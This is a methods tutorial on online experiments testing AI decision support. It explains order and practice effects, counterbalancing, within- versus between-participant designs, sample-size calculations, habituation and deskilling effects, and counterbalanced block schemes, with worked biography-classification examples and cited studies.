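# Designing online experiments on AI decision support: order effects, counterbalancing, practice trials and session length

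## What a study of AI decision support with online participants looks like

In AI decision support, an AI system gives a recommendation, a score or an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist may read a scan alongside a model's estimate of whether a nodule is malignant, or a loan officer may see a predicted risk of default. To test whether such advice improves decisions, researchers have people judge a series of cases with the AI and without it. Many recruit participants from online panels of paid volunteers, such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers use the difference in performance with and without the AI to measure its effect, but that difference also depends on when in the session people used the AI, how much they had practised by then and how tired they were. Much of the design work therefore goes into separating these influences from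 the effect of the AI.

### A session from start to finish

In a hypothetical experiment, 200 participants from Prolific each read 40 short biographies that leave out the job title, and decide whether each person is a schoolteacher or a professor. An AI's suggestion, which is right 80% of the time, appears beside half of the biographies. Real experiments are similar. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), some participants classified five practice biographies with feedback, then judged a set alone before working with the AI.

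A participant finds the invented study in Prolific's listings, which give its length (25 minutes) and pay ($5). A consent page explains what data the researchers keep and that participants may stop at any time. The instructions describe the task and show an example of the AI's suggestions. Participants then take a short comprehension quiz, with questions such as whether they may give a different answer from the AI's. Anyone who fails the quiz cannot continue. Those who pass do four practice trials before the main task and see the correct answer after each one.

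The main part of the experiment then begins. A case is one item to judge, here one biography. A trial is one decision by one participant on one case, so each participant contributes 40 trials and the whole experiment has 8,000. (A clinical trial is an entire experiment.) A condition is one version of the situation under comparison, and there are two here, no AI and AI advice. A block is a run of consecutive trials under one condition, and each participant completes two blocks of 20 biographies. The sequence is the order in which a participant meets the conditions. In the simplest version of the biography experiment, everyone completes the unaided block first. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, instead randomly assigned 197 Prolific participants to two sequences, AI-assisted then unassisted or the reverse.

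The software randomly assigns the biographies to the two blocks, and nobody sees the same one twice. The researchers prepared the suggestions in the AI block in advance, so that exactly 16 are right and 4 are wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 7 of them used a simulated AI like this one. After the last block, participants fill in a questionnaire on trust, effort and background. A debriefing page then explains what the researchers were testing and that some suggestions were wrong by design, and sends participants back to Prolific for payment.

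Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran almost this session on the Japanese platform Lancers for *More Isn't Always Better*. Participants gave consent, completed a tutorial and had to answer every question on a quiz correctly. They then practised on three cases with the answers revealed, and made 50 predictions about incomes, reoffending or speed dates with advice from AIs that were right 70% of the time. The session took about 50 minutes without a break, and participants earned $5.50. The researchers kept the data from 348 of the 365 people who completed it.

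### Why researchers use panels

An online panel can often fill 200 places cheaply within a day or two. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) paid 320 Prolific participants $5 each for a session that most finished within 20 minutes. The total, $1,600 before the platform's fee, would buy only a few hours of a specialist's time. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and the average study had about 309 of them.

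Numbers matter because single scores are noisy. Someone whose true accuracy is 70% will, by luck alone, vary from one set of 20 biographies to another with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 14.5 points. Averaging over *N* people divides this by √*N*, which leaves a standard error of about 4 points with 12 participants and about 1 point with 200. A 6-point benefit from the AI would be hard to make out in the small sample and plain in the large one. (Real differences in how much the AI helps each person would add somewhat to both figures.)

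Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) point out in *Incentive-Tuning*, a review of 97 such studies, that the decision has no real stakes for paid participants, so money can become their main motive.

### What the researchers measure

Accuracy is the share of trials with a correct final answer. Agreement is the share of answers that match the AI's suggestion. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Two participants in the AI block show why one needs all four:

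| Measure | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Wrong suggestions followed | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Accuracy | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Agreement | 17 of 20 (85%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Overreliance | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Underreliance | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

A and B are equally accurate, but A accepts the AI's errors and B rejects its good advice. Agreement alone would not show which of them uses the AI better. Someone who copied every suggestion would have 100% agreement, 100% overreliance and 80% accuracy, which is higher than either A's or B's accuracy. Overreliance is also measured on only four trials per person, so changing one answer moves it by 25 percentage points.

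The overreliance row shows the percentage of incorrect AI predictions that people accept, following Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Other researchers use a different denominator, which can give a very different result. Suppose A had answered each biography before seeing the suggestion, and had disagreed with the AI on 7 of the 20. The AI was right on 5 of those, and A switched on 3. A was right on the other 2, and gave up the correct answer once. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides correct answers abandoned for wrong advice by all initial disagreements. A's overreliance is 1 in 7, or 14%, by that formula, compared with 75% in the table. Both numbers are correct under their own definitions, so comparing overreliance across papers requires checking the denominators.

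People can make better decisions with an AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, use "human augmentation" to mean that people with the AI do better than people alone. "Human-AI synergy" is stricter and means that they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. Their examples are one research team's results on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. In classifying bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy. If participants in the biography study average 65% in the unaided block and 75% in the AI block, they gain 10 points but still score 5 points below the AI alone.

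In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 below the better of the two working separately. Only 171 of their 1,955 effect sizes included a score for the AI alone. In most decision-support experiments, researchers already know which suggestions were right, so they can easily compute that score and have little excuse for leaving it out.

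The questionnaire measures self-reported trust, for example by asking participants to rate the statement "I could trust the AI's suggestions" from 1 to 7. If A answers 6 and B answers 3, their ratings match their behaviour, but ratings and behaviour can differ because trust is an attitude and reliance is something people do. As Raees and Papangelis note, a person may have little trust in a system and still depend on it.

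### When practice passes for help from the AI

The biography participants scored 65% in the unaided block and 75% in the AI block, a gain of 10 points. Suppose that 4 of those points came from practice on the first 20 biographies. Participants would then have scored 69% in the second block without the AI, so the AI added only 6 points. The researchers, who see only the two scores, would attribute all 10 points to the AI.

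The large sample does not correct the error. With a standard error of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 12, which excludes the true value. More participants would narrow the interval around the same wrong estimate.

If everyone had used the AI first, they would have scored 71% with it and then 69% without it, and the study would have underestimated the benefit at 2 points. Counterbalancing, here by giving each order to half of the participants, averages the 10 and the 2 to the correct 6, provided that only practice carries over between blocks. The order can also determine whether the study finds synergy. If the AI alone were right 73% of the time, participants who used it second would outperform it, with 75%, but those who used it first would not, with 71%.

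Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, describe the same problem with a study of background music in which everyone solves problems first in silence and then with music. Real studies of AI have this problem too. Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, had 36 health workers in Lagos answer 15 patients' questions from their own knowledge and usual resources, and then answer the same 15 with ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the second set of answers higher on every measure. ChatGPT may well account for much of the improvement, but the workers had already thought each question through, and the design cannot separate the two effects. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 experiments and found 21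 (7.7%) in which people did each task first without the algorithm and then with it.

A practice gain of 4 points would be modest on some tasks. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), Prolific participants solved logic puzzles in three phases over roughly 36 minutes. The 75 people who never used the AI went from 2.03 correctly placed objects per minute in the first phase to 3.86 in the last. Biographies should show a smaller gain, because the puzzles were probably new to most participants, the correct solution appeared after each one, and the measure mixes speed with accuracy. The safest course is to measure the gain with a group that works without AI throughout. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) used a fixed order, 20 cases alone and then 20 with AI, but also had a group of 59 people who did both batches alone. In the biography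 experiment, such a group would have gone from 65% to 69%, revealing the practice effect.

### Kinds of order effect

Practice is one of several order effects, which are changes in responses caused by when something appears rather than by what it is. The textbook chapter *Experimental Design* counts practice and fatigue as forms of carryover. Treating them separately from carryover is more useful, because practice and fatigue build up under any condition, while carryover depends on which condition came before.

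- Practice effects are gains from having done more trials. Participants learn which phrases tend to mark a professor, and they stop hunting for the buttons.
- Fatigue effects are losses from having done more trials. In an AI block at the end of a long session they may show up as high agreement, since copying the suggestion is the quickest way to finish.
- Carryover is the influence of an earlier condition on behaviour in a later one. In a cancer-diagnosis task that *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes, people who had full AI assistance on cases 1 to 15 and then lost it were right on 87.7% of the later cases, against 77.8% for people who had never had it.
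- The position of the AI's errors matters even within one block. The four wrong suggestions could all come in the first five trials or in the last five, and Wang and Baiocchi cite experiments in which early mistakes made people sceptical and led to underreliance later.
- The order of advice and answer within a trial can differ as well. In the biography experiment the suggestion appears together with the text. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants first gave an answer of their own, then saw the advice and could revise, so they met the AI with a judgement already made.

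## Choosing between one condition per person, several in blocks, and mixing trial by trial

In the biography experiment, each of the 200 participants did one block without the AI and one block with it. The researchers could have divided the same 8,000 trials differently. They could have shown 100 people the AI's suggestions on all 40 biographies and the other 100 none. Or they could have randomly chosen whether to show suggestions before each biography, so that every participant saw them on about half.

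In a between-participants design, which medical researchers call a parallel design, each person gets one condition. In a within-participants design, each person gets both conditions, either in separate blocks or in a random mix from trial to trial. Medical researchers call the block version a crossover, and Wang and Baiocchi call the trial-by-trial version interleaved.

A within-participants design needs fewer people because it compares them with themselves. But someone who has worked with the AI may then decide differently from someone who never saw it, which makes their unassisted trials a doubtful baseline. Participants change condition once in the block design, but if a coin toss sets the condition for each trial, they change about 20 times and never get a long run of either.

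### How many people each design needs

Suppose that scores vary between people with a standard deviation of σ in either condition, and that *r* is the correlation between a person's score with the AI and the same person's score without it. In a between-participants design with *N* people, half in each condition, each group's mean has a variance of σ²/(*N*/2). The difference between the two means has the sum of those variances:

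Between participants: 4σ²/*N*

In a within-participants design each of the *N* people has two scores. The difference between them has a variance of σ² + σ² − 2*r*σ², or 2σ²(1 − *r*), and averaging over *N* people gives:

Within participants: 2σ²(1 − *r*)/*N*

The two designs are equally precise when these variances are equal, which requires

*N*(between) / *N*(within) = 4σ² / 2σ²(1 − *r*) = 2/(1 − *r*)

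Collecting two scores per person halves the number of people a study needs. Any further saving comes from consistent differences in skill. Someone who reads biographies well does so in both conditions, so their skill cancels out of the difference between conditions. If *r* is the correlation between a person's two scores, a between-participants design needs twice as many people at *r* = 0, four times as many at *r* = 0.5 and ten times as many at *r* = 0.8. *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs* (Lakens, 2016) gives the inverse of this ratio, taken from a textbook by Maxwell and Delaney. In Lakens's example, 128 people in a between-participants design become 64 at *r* = 0. At *r* = 0.5 they would become 32.

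The value of *r* depends on how much participants differ in skill and on how many trials each score is based on. Suppose the true accuracy of the biography participants has a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 biographies per score, chance adds variation with a standard deviation of about 10 points. About half the variance in scores then comes from differences in skill, so *r* is about 0.5.

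The formula gives a ratio of about 4 if people in the between-participants design do only 20 biographies each, but they have time for 40 because they have no second condition to complete. The extra biographies reduce the random variation in each person's score, which lowers the ratio to about 2.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point benefit at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 133 people in a between-participants design and about 46 in a within-participants one. At $5 each, that is $665 against $230. Both figures assume that the AI helps everyone equally. If it doesn't, both designs need more people and the ratio shrinks a little further. For an experiment with radiologists, the same ratio could determine whether the study is feasible.

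In a compromise design, everyone does an unaided block first, and a random half then get the AI for the second block. Researchers can then compare the two groups' gains. According to a post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, comparing gains is more precise than comparing final scores only when the correlation between the two scores, *r*, is above 0.5. Subtracting the first score removes differences in skill but adds that score's random noise, and at *r* = 0.5 the two effects cancel. Entering the first score as a covariate in a regression avoids this problem. At *r* = 0.5, it cuts the variance by a quarter relative to comparing final scores alone.

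### Does measuring people twice change the effect?

Survey researchers have tested this by running the same experiments with people measured once and with people measured twice. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six experiments and found no significant difference between the two designs' estimates. They estimate that a design that measures people twice needs about 200 to 600 respondents where a design with a single measurement needs about 1,000. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, made the same comparison with 13,163 American adults from Prolific and two other panels, and found that effects were consistently a little smaller when people answered twice. They still recommend repeated measures for most surveys because the gain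 in precision outweighs the small bias.

These results probably don't transfer to decision support, where a participant who has just judged 20 biographies with an AI may have become better at the task and learned to trust or distrust the AI. In one of the experiments, respondents only say whether they support government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", so they have no skill to acquire between the two questions and no AI to learn about.

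Researchers who leave time between blocks for the effects of the first condition to wear off may also lose participants. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 68 people enrolled in a crossover experiment with 28 days between the session with AI and the session without. Seventeen of them, a quarter, did not return for the second session (7 of the 34 who started without the AI and 10 of the 34 who started with it), so the researchers analysed the remaining 51. A panel experiment that runs both blocks in one sitting mostly avoids this loss, but it leaves no time for the effects of the first condition to wear off.

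In a counterbalanced block design, the first block is a valid between-participants experiment on its own, because no participant has yet seen the other condition (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*). Researchers who come to doubt the second block can therefore still report the first, with less precision. Mixing conditions trial by trial does not allow this, since only the first trial is free of earlier exposure.

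### What researchers have chosen so far

The 274 experiments in Wang and Baiocchi's review come from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. About three quarters took place in laboratory or vignette settings, and more than half concern medicine.

| Design | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One condition per person | 124 | 45% |
| Random sequence of conditions for each person | 65 | 24% |
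| Mixed trial by trial | 46 | 17% |
| Every task first without the AI, then with it | 21 | 8% |
| Random assignment of whole groups, such as hospitals | 11 | 4% |
| Assisted and unassisted decisions in random runs | 6 | 2% |
| Not specified | 1 | under 1% |

The median experiment had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each. Experiments that randomised individual decisions had a median of 27.5 people, against 100.5 in those that randomised people, and each person made more decisions (about 51 against 25). This pattern is expected from the sample-size formula, since mixing conditions trial by trial requires fewer people and researchers short of people use it.

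In all 274 experiments, at least some people used the AI more than once, but only 51 (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the AI was removed.

The counts are approximate. Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, ran the search and screened the abstracts and full texts, narrowing 5,000 records to 289 papers. Wang then checked the data Elicit had extracted and removed 43 papers that did not qualify. Wang also corrected the design type 95 times and the entry on repeated exposure 36 times, including 22 changes from "no" to "yes". That is a high error rate, though the manual check presumably caught most of the errors. The authors describe no similar check of the papers Elicit rejected, so some eligible experiments may be missing.

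### Four effects in place of one

"The effect of the AI" is ambiguous once people change with exposure. A person's accuracy on a given trial may depend on whether the AI is there now and on whether it was there before. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects from these two facts. Write *Y*(earlier, now) for average accuracy on trial *t*. The first position is 1 if people had the AI on every earlier trial and 0 if they had it on none, and the second is 1 if they have it on trial *t*. Suppose that on the last biography, trial 40, the averages are:

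- *Y*(0,0) = 70% for people who have never had the AI
- *Y*(0,1) = 78% for people who get it now for the first time
- *Y*(1,1) = 75% for people who have had it throughout
- *Y*(1,0) = 68% for people who had it until now and have just lost it

| Effect | Formula | On trial 40 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) | +5 points | Having the AI always, compared with never |
| Immediate (δ) | *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0) | +8 points | Getting it for the first time |
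| Habituation (Δ) | *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1) | −3 points | Being used to it, compared with new to it |
| Skilling (λ) | *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0) | −2 points | Losing it, compared with never having had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation, here 8 − 3 = 5 points. A researcher who measured only the global effect would conclude that the AI helps modestly. The breakdown shows that the AI helps a good deal at first and then loses part of its value, which suggests looking at how people use it before trying to improve its accuracy. If the AI instead did harm at first and helped later, the remedy would be realistic training before the first real decision.

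The breakdown also separates habituation from practice. Suppose the global effect fell from 10 points on the first trial, when nobody had any history, to 5 on the last, while the immediate effect fell from 10 to 8. Then 3 of the 5 lost points are habituation. The other 2 are unrelated to exposure to the AI and could reflect people getting better at the task and needing less help.

The signs don't show why habituation is negative. People may have stopped checking the AI's suggestions or started ignoring them. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews to find out. If researchers know which suggestions were wrong, they can also look at how reliance changes across trials. Growing overreliance would suggest that people had stopped checking the suggestions, and growing underreliance would suggest that they had started ignoring them.

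A negative skilling effect is one definition of deskilling, the feared loss of skill at a task among people who rely on an AI for it. A positive effect means that people learned something from the AI. The cancer-diagnosis participants who did better after losing the AI than the group that never had it would be an example.

### Staggered starts and stops

A plain between-participants design estimates the global effect on every trial but none of the other three, because nobody starts or stops using the AI. In a two-block design, people do start or stop, but all on the same trial. On trial 21 of the biography experiment, half the participants have just gained the AI and the other half have just lost it. The difference between these groups is *Y*(0,1) − *Y*(1,0), which is the immediate effect minus the skilling effect, and the design has no third group that could separate the two effects.

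Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to stagger the changes. Some people always have the AI, some never do, and the rest either start or stop using it partway through, at different times. They call this a stepped double wedge design, after the two triangles that the starts and stops make on a chart. The staggered starts come from Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), who used them in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* for cases such as promotional mail that people gradually learn to ignore. Wang and Baiocchi added the stops and the two constant groups.

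Changing at every possible trial would take 80 groups for 40 biographies. A more workable version cuts the session into five periods of eight biographies and lets changes happen only between periods. Wang and Baiocchi also derive how many people to put in each group so as to keep the worst-case total error across the four effects as low as possible. For 200 people and five periods, their formula gives roughly this:

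| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | – | – | – | 30 |
| Start in 2 | – | AI | AI | AI | AI | 19 |
| Start in 3 | – | – | AI | AI | AI | 20 |
| Start in 4 | – | – | – | AI | AI | 21 |
| Start in 5 | – | – | – | – | AI | 24 |
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | 25 |
| Stop in 2 | AI | – | – | – | – | 14 |
| Stop in 3 | AI | AI | – | – | – | 14 |
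| Stop in 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | – | 15 |
| Stop in 5 | AI | AI | AI | AI | – | 18 |

In period 3, 58 people have had the AI from the beginning without a break (the "always" group and those who stop in period 4 or 5), and another 75 have never had it. Comparing these two groups gives the global effect. Comparing the 20 people who start in period 3 with the 75 gives the immediate effect, and comparing them with the 58 gives habituation. Comparing the 14 who stop in period 3 with the 75 gives the skilling effect.

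With only fourteen people, eight biographies each and the spread of skill assumed above, the skilling estimate for that one period would have a standard error of about 5.5 points, which is too large to detect a 2-point loss. Averaging over the periods helps, but not enough. The estimate of the global effect is also less precise, because by period 5 only the "always" and "never" groups, 55 of the 200 people, can contribute to it. The design therefore suits experiments with many hundreds of people, or ones where a pilot has already shown large changes over the session. Only two of the 274 experiments in the review used even the simpler version with staggered starts alone, and both assigned whole groups of decision-makers.

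### How mixing understates growing reliance

Mixing conditions trial by trial controls well for practice and fatigue, because each person sees both conditions at every stage of the session. But each person uses the AI on only about half the trials, so the experiment would miss any change in behavior that comes with steady use.

Wang and Baiocchi calculate the size of the error for several simple models of behaviour. One is growing automation bias, in which people agree with the AI more readily as they see more of it, whether or not it is right. The memory of past exposure, *S*, starts at zero. After each trial, *S* is multiplied by the memory parameter ρ, and (1 − ρ) is added if the AI appeared on that trial. A higher ρ means that past exposure fades more slowly. On a trial with the AI, the chance of agreeing with it is a baseline, plus a fixed immediate boost, plus β times *S*, where β is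 the exposure coefficient.

This example uses ρ = 0.8, β = 0.2, an AI that is right 80% of the time, and 28 trials (the median in the review). For someone who always has the AI, *S* starts at 0, rises to 0.2 and then 0.36, and approaches 1, averaging 0.82 over the session. For someone who has the AI on a random half of trials, *S* approaches 0.5 and averages 0.41. Exposure therefore adds 16.4 percentage points of agreement when the AI is always available, but 8.2 when trials with and without it are mixed.

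Agreement then has to become accuracy. On a two-way choice, a person who agrees with this AI is right 80% of the time and a person who disagrees is right 20% of the time, so each extra point of agreement is worth 0.6 points of accuracy. Exposure adds 9.9 points of accuracy under steady use and 4.9 under mixing. The experiment misses the other 4.9. In general, with a share *p* of trials assisted, an AI of accuracy μ and *T* trials:

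Bias = −(1 − *p*)(2μ − 1)β × [1 − (1 − ρᵀ)/(*T*(1 − ρ))]

For these values, the part before the square bracket is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or −6 points, and the bracket is 0.82. As the session gets longer, the bracket approaches 1, so the bias grows toward −6 points.

An error of 4.9 points can be large relative to the effect being measured. If seeing the AI for the first time raised agreement by 5 points, or accuracy by 3 points, the true global effect over the session would be 12.9 points, and the mixed experiment would measure 7.9. Steady users would be benefiting even more by the last trial, and the measured effect would be about 7 points below the effect on them. The experiment would also understate the AI's risks, putting overreliance 8.2 points too low, because in this model people agree more with wrong suggestions as well as right ones.

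Other kinds of adaptation give other errors. In the alert-fatigue model, people trust the AI less each time they see it make a mistake, which they can only do if they learn the correct answers as they go. In the calibrated-reliance model, people get better with exposure at telling good advice from bad. The same parameters, with β negative for alert fatigue, give these errors in the estimated effect on accuracy:

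| What grows with exposure | Error over 28 trials | Limit for long sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | −4.9 points | −6 points |
| Alert fatigue | +1.0 point | +1.2 points |
| Calibrated reliance | −8.2 points | −10 points |

All three models assume that performance on the unassisted trials is unaffected. If people learn from the AI and then do better without it, unassisted performance in a mixed experiment will be too high, which is another reason the estimate will be too low.

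### When the bias is worth accepting

A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one that is too noisy. Unlike the staggered design, mixing cancels out differences in skill. Wang and Baiocchi compare the two designs by the root-mean-square error of their estimates of the global effect, a measure of total error that combines bias and random error. In their simulations of automation bias, the staggered design had the lower total error only above about 175 people when the exposure coefficient was 0.2, about 833 when it was 0.1, and about 3,678 when it was 0.05. The threshold rises more than fourfold each time the coefficient halves because the squared bias falls to a quarter, and it takes roughly four times as many people to reduce the random error to match.

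At the median sample size of 89 people, mixing did better than the staggered design at all three strengths of automation bias. The case for mixing was even stronger for alert fatigue, where the staggered design did better only with a coefficient of −0.2 and more than about 5,800 people. The case was weaker for calibrated reliance, where the staggered design did better above about 1,247 people at a coefficient of 0.05, above about 260 at 0.1, and at every sample size at 0.2. These numbers depend on the simulation's settings, including how much people differ from one another.

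The comparison is a little unfair to unbiased designs, though, because a researcher who wants only the global effect doesn't need staggered groups and can run a plain between-participants experiment, in which everyone contributes to the estimate. In the biography experiment, with 200 people, 40 trials each and the spread of skill assumed earlier, the standard error would be about 1.7 points for that design and 1.0 for mixing. Mixing would also have a bias of about 5.3, 2.6 or 1.3 points for exposure coefficients of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Combining bias and standard error, its total error would be roughly 5, 3 or 1.7 points, so it would only match the between-participants design at the weakest coefficient and do clearly worse at the other two. With 30 people, the between-participants design would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, and mixing would beat it at the two weaker coefficients.

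### Two judges and an unknown direction of bias

Researchers who mix conditions trial by trial can correct for the resulting bias only if they know how people adapt. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show with a small example that even the direction of the correction depends on how people adapt.

Two identical judges share a set of cases, and an algorithm can recommend whether to detain each defendant. In one version of the experiment, each judge sees the recommendation on a random half of their cases. In the other, the first judge sees it on every case and the second judge on none. Both versions have the same number of cases with a recommendation, but they differ in how much each judge has seen of the algorithm.

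When the recommendation conflicts with a judge's own view, the judge follows it with some probability. Suppose that this probability is *b* + *a* times the share of past cases on which the judge saw a recommendation. Let *g* be the average gap between the algorithm's detention rate and the judges' own. (Raji and Liu write ρ for this gap, which has nothing to do with the memory parameter above.) With *b* = 0.5, *a* = 0.4 and *g* = 0.25, the estimated effects on the detention rate are:

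- Half of each judge's cases: *g*(*b* + *a*/2) = 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5 points
- All or none: *g*(*b* + *a*) = 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5 points

Mixing understates the effect of full use by *ag*/2, or 5 points. Suppose instead that judges have limited capacity to act on warnings, and follow the algorithm less as they see more "high risk" predictions. If half of all predictions are high risk, the probability that a judge follows the algorithm falls by *a* × 0.5 times the share of past cases with a recommendation. The estimates become 0.25 × 0.4 = 10 points with mixing and 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5 points with all or none, so mixing now overstates the effect by 2.5 points. Mixing also overstates the effect if judges lose trust as they see the algorithm make mistakes.

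The data from a mixed experiment would not reliably show which of these had happened. Raji and Liu's real example is an experiment by Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. Imai and colleagues tested for spillover between cases and found none that was statistically significant. But their test reshuffled which cases had scores while keeping the share at one half, so it could not detect a judge responding to that overall share rather than to the order of the cases. When Raji and Liu used the data from that experiment to simulate several judges who saw scores for different shares of their cases, the estimated effect changed by up to ten times for some groups of defendants and hardly at all for others. The simulation assumes that judges respond to the share, so it shows how much the design could matter but is not evidence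 that the real judge behaved this way.

In the all-or-none version with two real judges, one judge might be stricter than the other, and researchers would wrongly attribute the difference to the algorithm. Such differences average out only across many decision-makers. Courts and hospitals struggle to supply that many, but researchers can recruit them from an online panel in a day.

### Matching the design to the question

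Greenwald (1976) argues in *Within-Subjects Designs* that neither kind of design is the neutral standard for judging the other. People respond to a condition in the context of what they have already seen, whether that was several conditions or the same one repeatedly. The better design is the one whose context resembles the situation the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. For decision support, the choice therefore depends mostly on how people will use the AI.

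- **What happens if people have the AI on every case?** This is the usual question, and it calls for one condition per person. On a panel the extra participants cost a few hundred dollars for an effect of around 6 points. An effect half that size takes four times as many people, which is still often affordable.
- **What happens if the AI gives advice on only some cases?** Some systems speak up only when they are confident or when a case looks unusual. Mixing trial by trial is then realistic, provided that the share of assisted trials is close to the share in real use. The unassisted trials estimate how people decide when the system is silent, and a separate group that never has the AI is still necessary to find out whether the system as a whole helps.
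- **What is the effect when only a few dozen specialists are available?** A between-participants design will be too noisy, so the choice is between counterbalanced blocks and mixing. Blocks are the safer default, because each person gets a run of steady use and the first block can stand alone. Mixing makes sense if there is good reason to think that people adapt little, for instance because they already use the system every day.
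- **Does the benefit grow or fade, and what happens when the AI goes away?** Only staggered starts and stops answer all of this, and they need a large sample. A researcher who cares about deskilling alone can manage with two groups, one that loses the AI partway through and one that never has it.
- **Which of two explanations or displays do people use better?** Seeing both can tell participants what the experiment is about, a problem that Greenwald calls sensitisation. It can also teach them a way of checking the AI that they then apply under either display. One display per person avoids both problems, unless real users will be switching between the two.

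## Building counterbalanced block sequences

When each participant works through several conditions in blocks, researchers must decide which sequence each person gets and which cases go into each block. icoglab's *Randomization in Experimental Design*, a course page on online experiments, separates three jobs: assigning people to conditions, ordering blocks and trials, and assigning cases to conditions. This separation is useful because researchers can get one job right and another wrong. They should first count the conditions, then choose a scheme for the sequences, assign cases, allocate participants, and check the balance after exclusions.

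Suppose the biography researchers now want to compare four conditions instead of two, with ten biographies in each block:

- A: no AI
- B: the AI's suggestion
- C: the suggestion with a confidence score
- D: the suggestion with a written explanation

### Counting the conditions

Only the conditions that each participant completes lengthen the block sequence. Crossing factors multiplies the number of conditions, so splitting each of the four conditions into easy and hard biographies would give eight conditions and 40,320 possible orders. Researchers can avoid this by assigning different levels of one factor to different participants, or by nesting one factor inside another.

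In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) nested their conditions within blocks. Participants supervised a simulated AI agent on three kinds of task (online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked). For each kind, they checked the agent's work at points along the way in one condition and only at the end in the other. Ordering these six conditions freely would have allowed 720 sequences. The study instead made each kind of task a block and put the two ways of checking back to back inside it. This leaves six orders of blocks and two orders within each block, or at most 48 sequences.

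### Choosing a scheme

| Scheme | 3 conditions | 4 | 5 | 6 | What it balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | up to 6 | up to 24 | up to 120 | up to 720 | Everything, but only on average |
| Full counterbalancing | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | Every possible order |
| Latin square | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Position |
| Williams design | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 | Position and the condition just before |

With random order, the software draws a new order for each participant. This introduces no bias, but chance can leave one condition in late positions more often than another. In the original two-condition experiment, the AI's estimated benefit was 8 points higher for people who used it second. If a coin toss sets each person's order, the uneven split adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points with 200 participants and 1.2 points with 12. The standard errors from other sources were already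 about 1 and 4 points. Random order is therefore acceptable in a large panel experiment, and the other schemes improve precision modestly.

Full counterbalancing uses every order equally often. With *n* conditions there are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 orders. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) used all 24 orders of four conditions. Their 232 Prolific participants judged whether the last reply in a conversation between a person and a chatbot was toxic, in four blocks of seven conversations. Participants always saw how one group of human annotators had labelled the conversation. The blocks differed in the extra help: none, features from an existing tool, signals from a model the researchers had trained, or a bare AI verdict. Accuracy was 60.9% with the trained model's signals and between 48% and 50% in the other three conditions.

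The 232 participants could not be divided evenly among the 24 orders. The most even split would put ten people in 16 of the orders and nine in the other eight. Guo and colleagues report that they randomised participants to the orders, and if the software drew each person's order independently, the groups probably ranged from about 4 to about 16 people. "Full counterbalancing" would then describe the list of orders better than the sample. Any imbalance matters little here, because accuracy barely changed with block position. The estimated effect was −0.01 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 percentage points either way.

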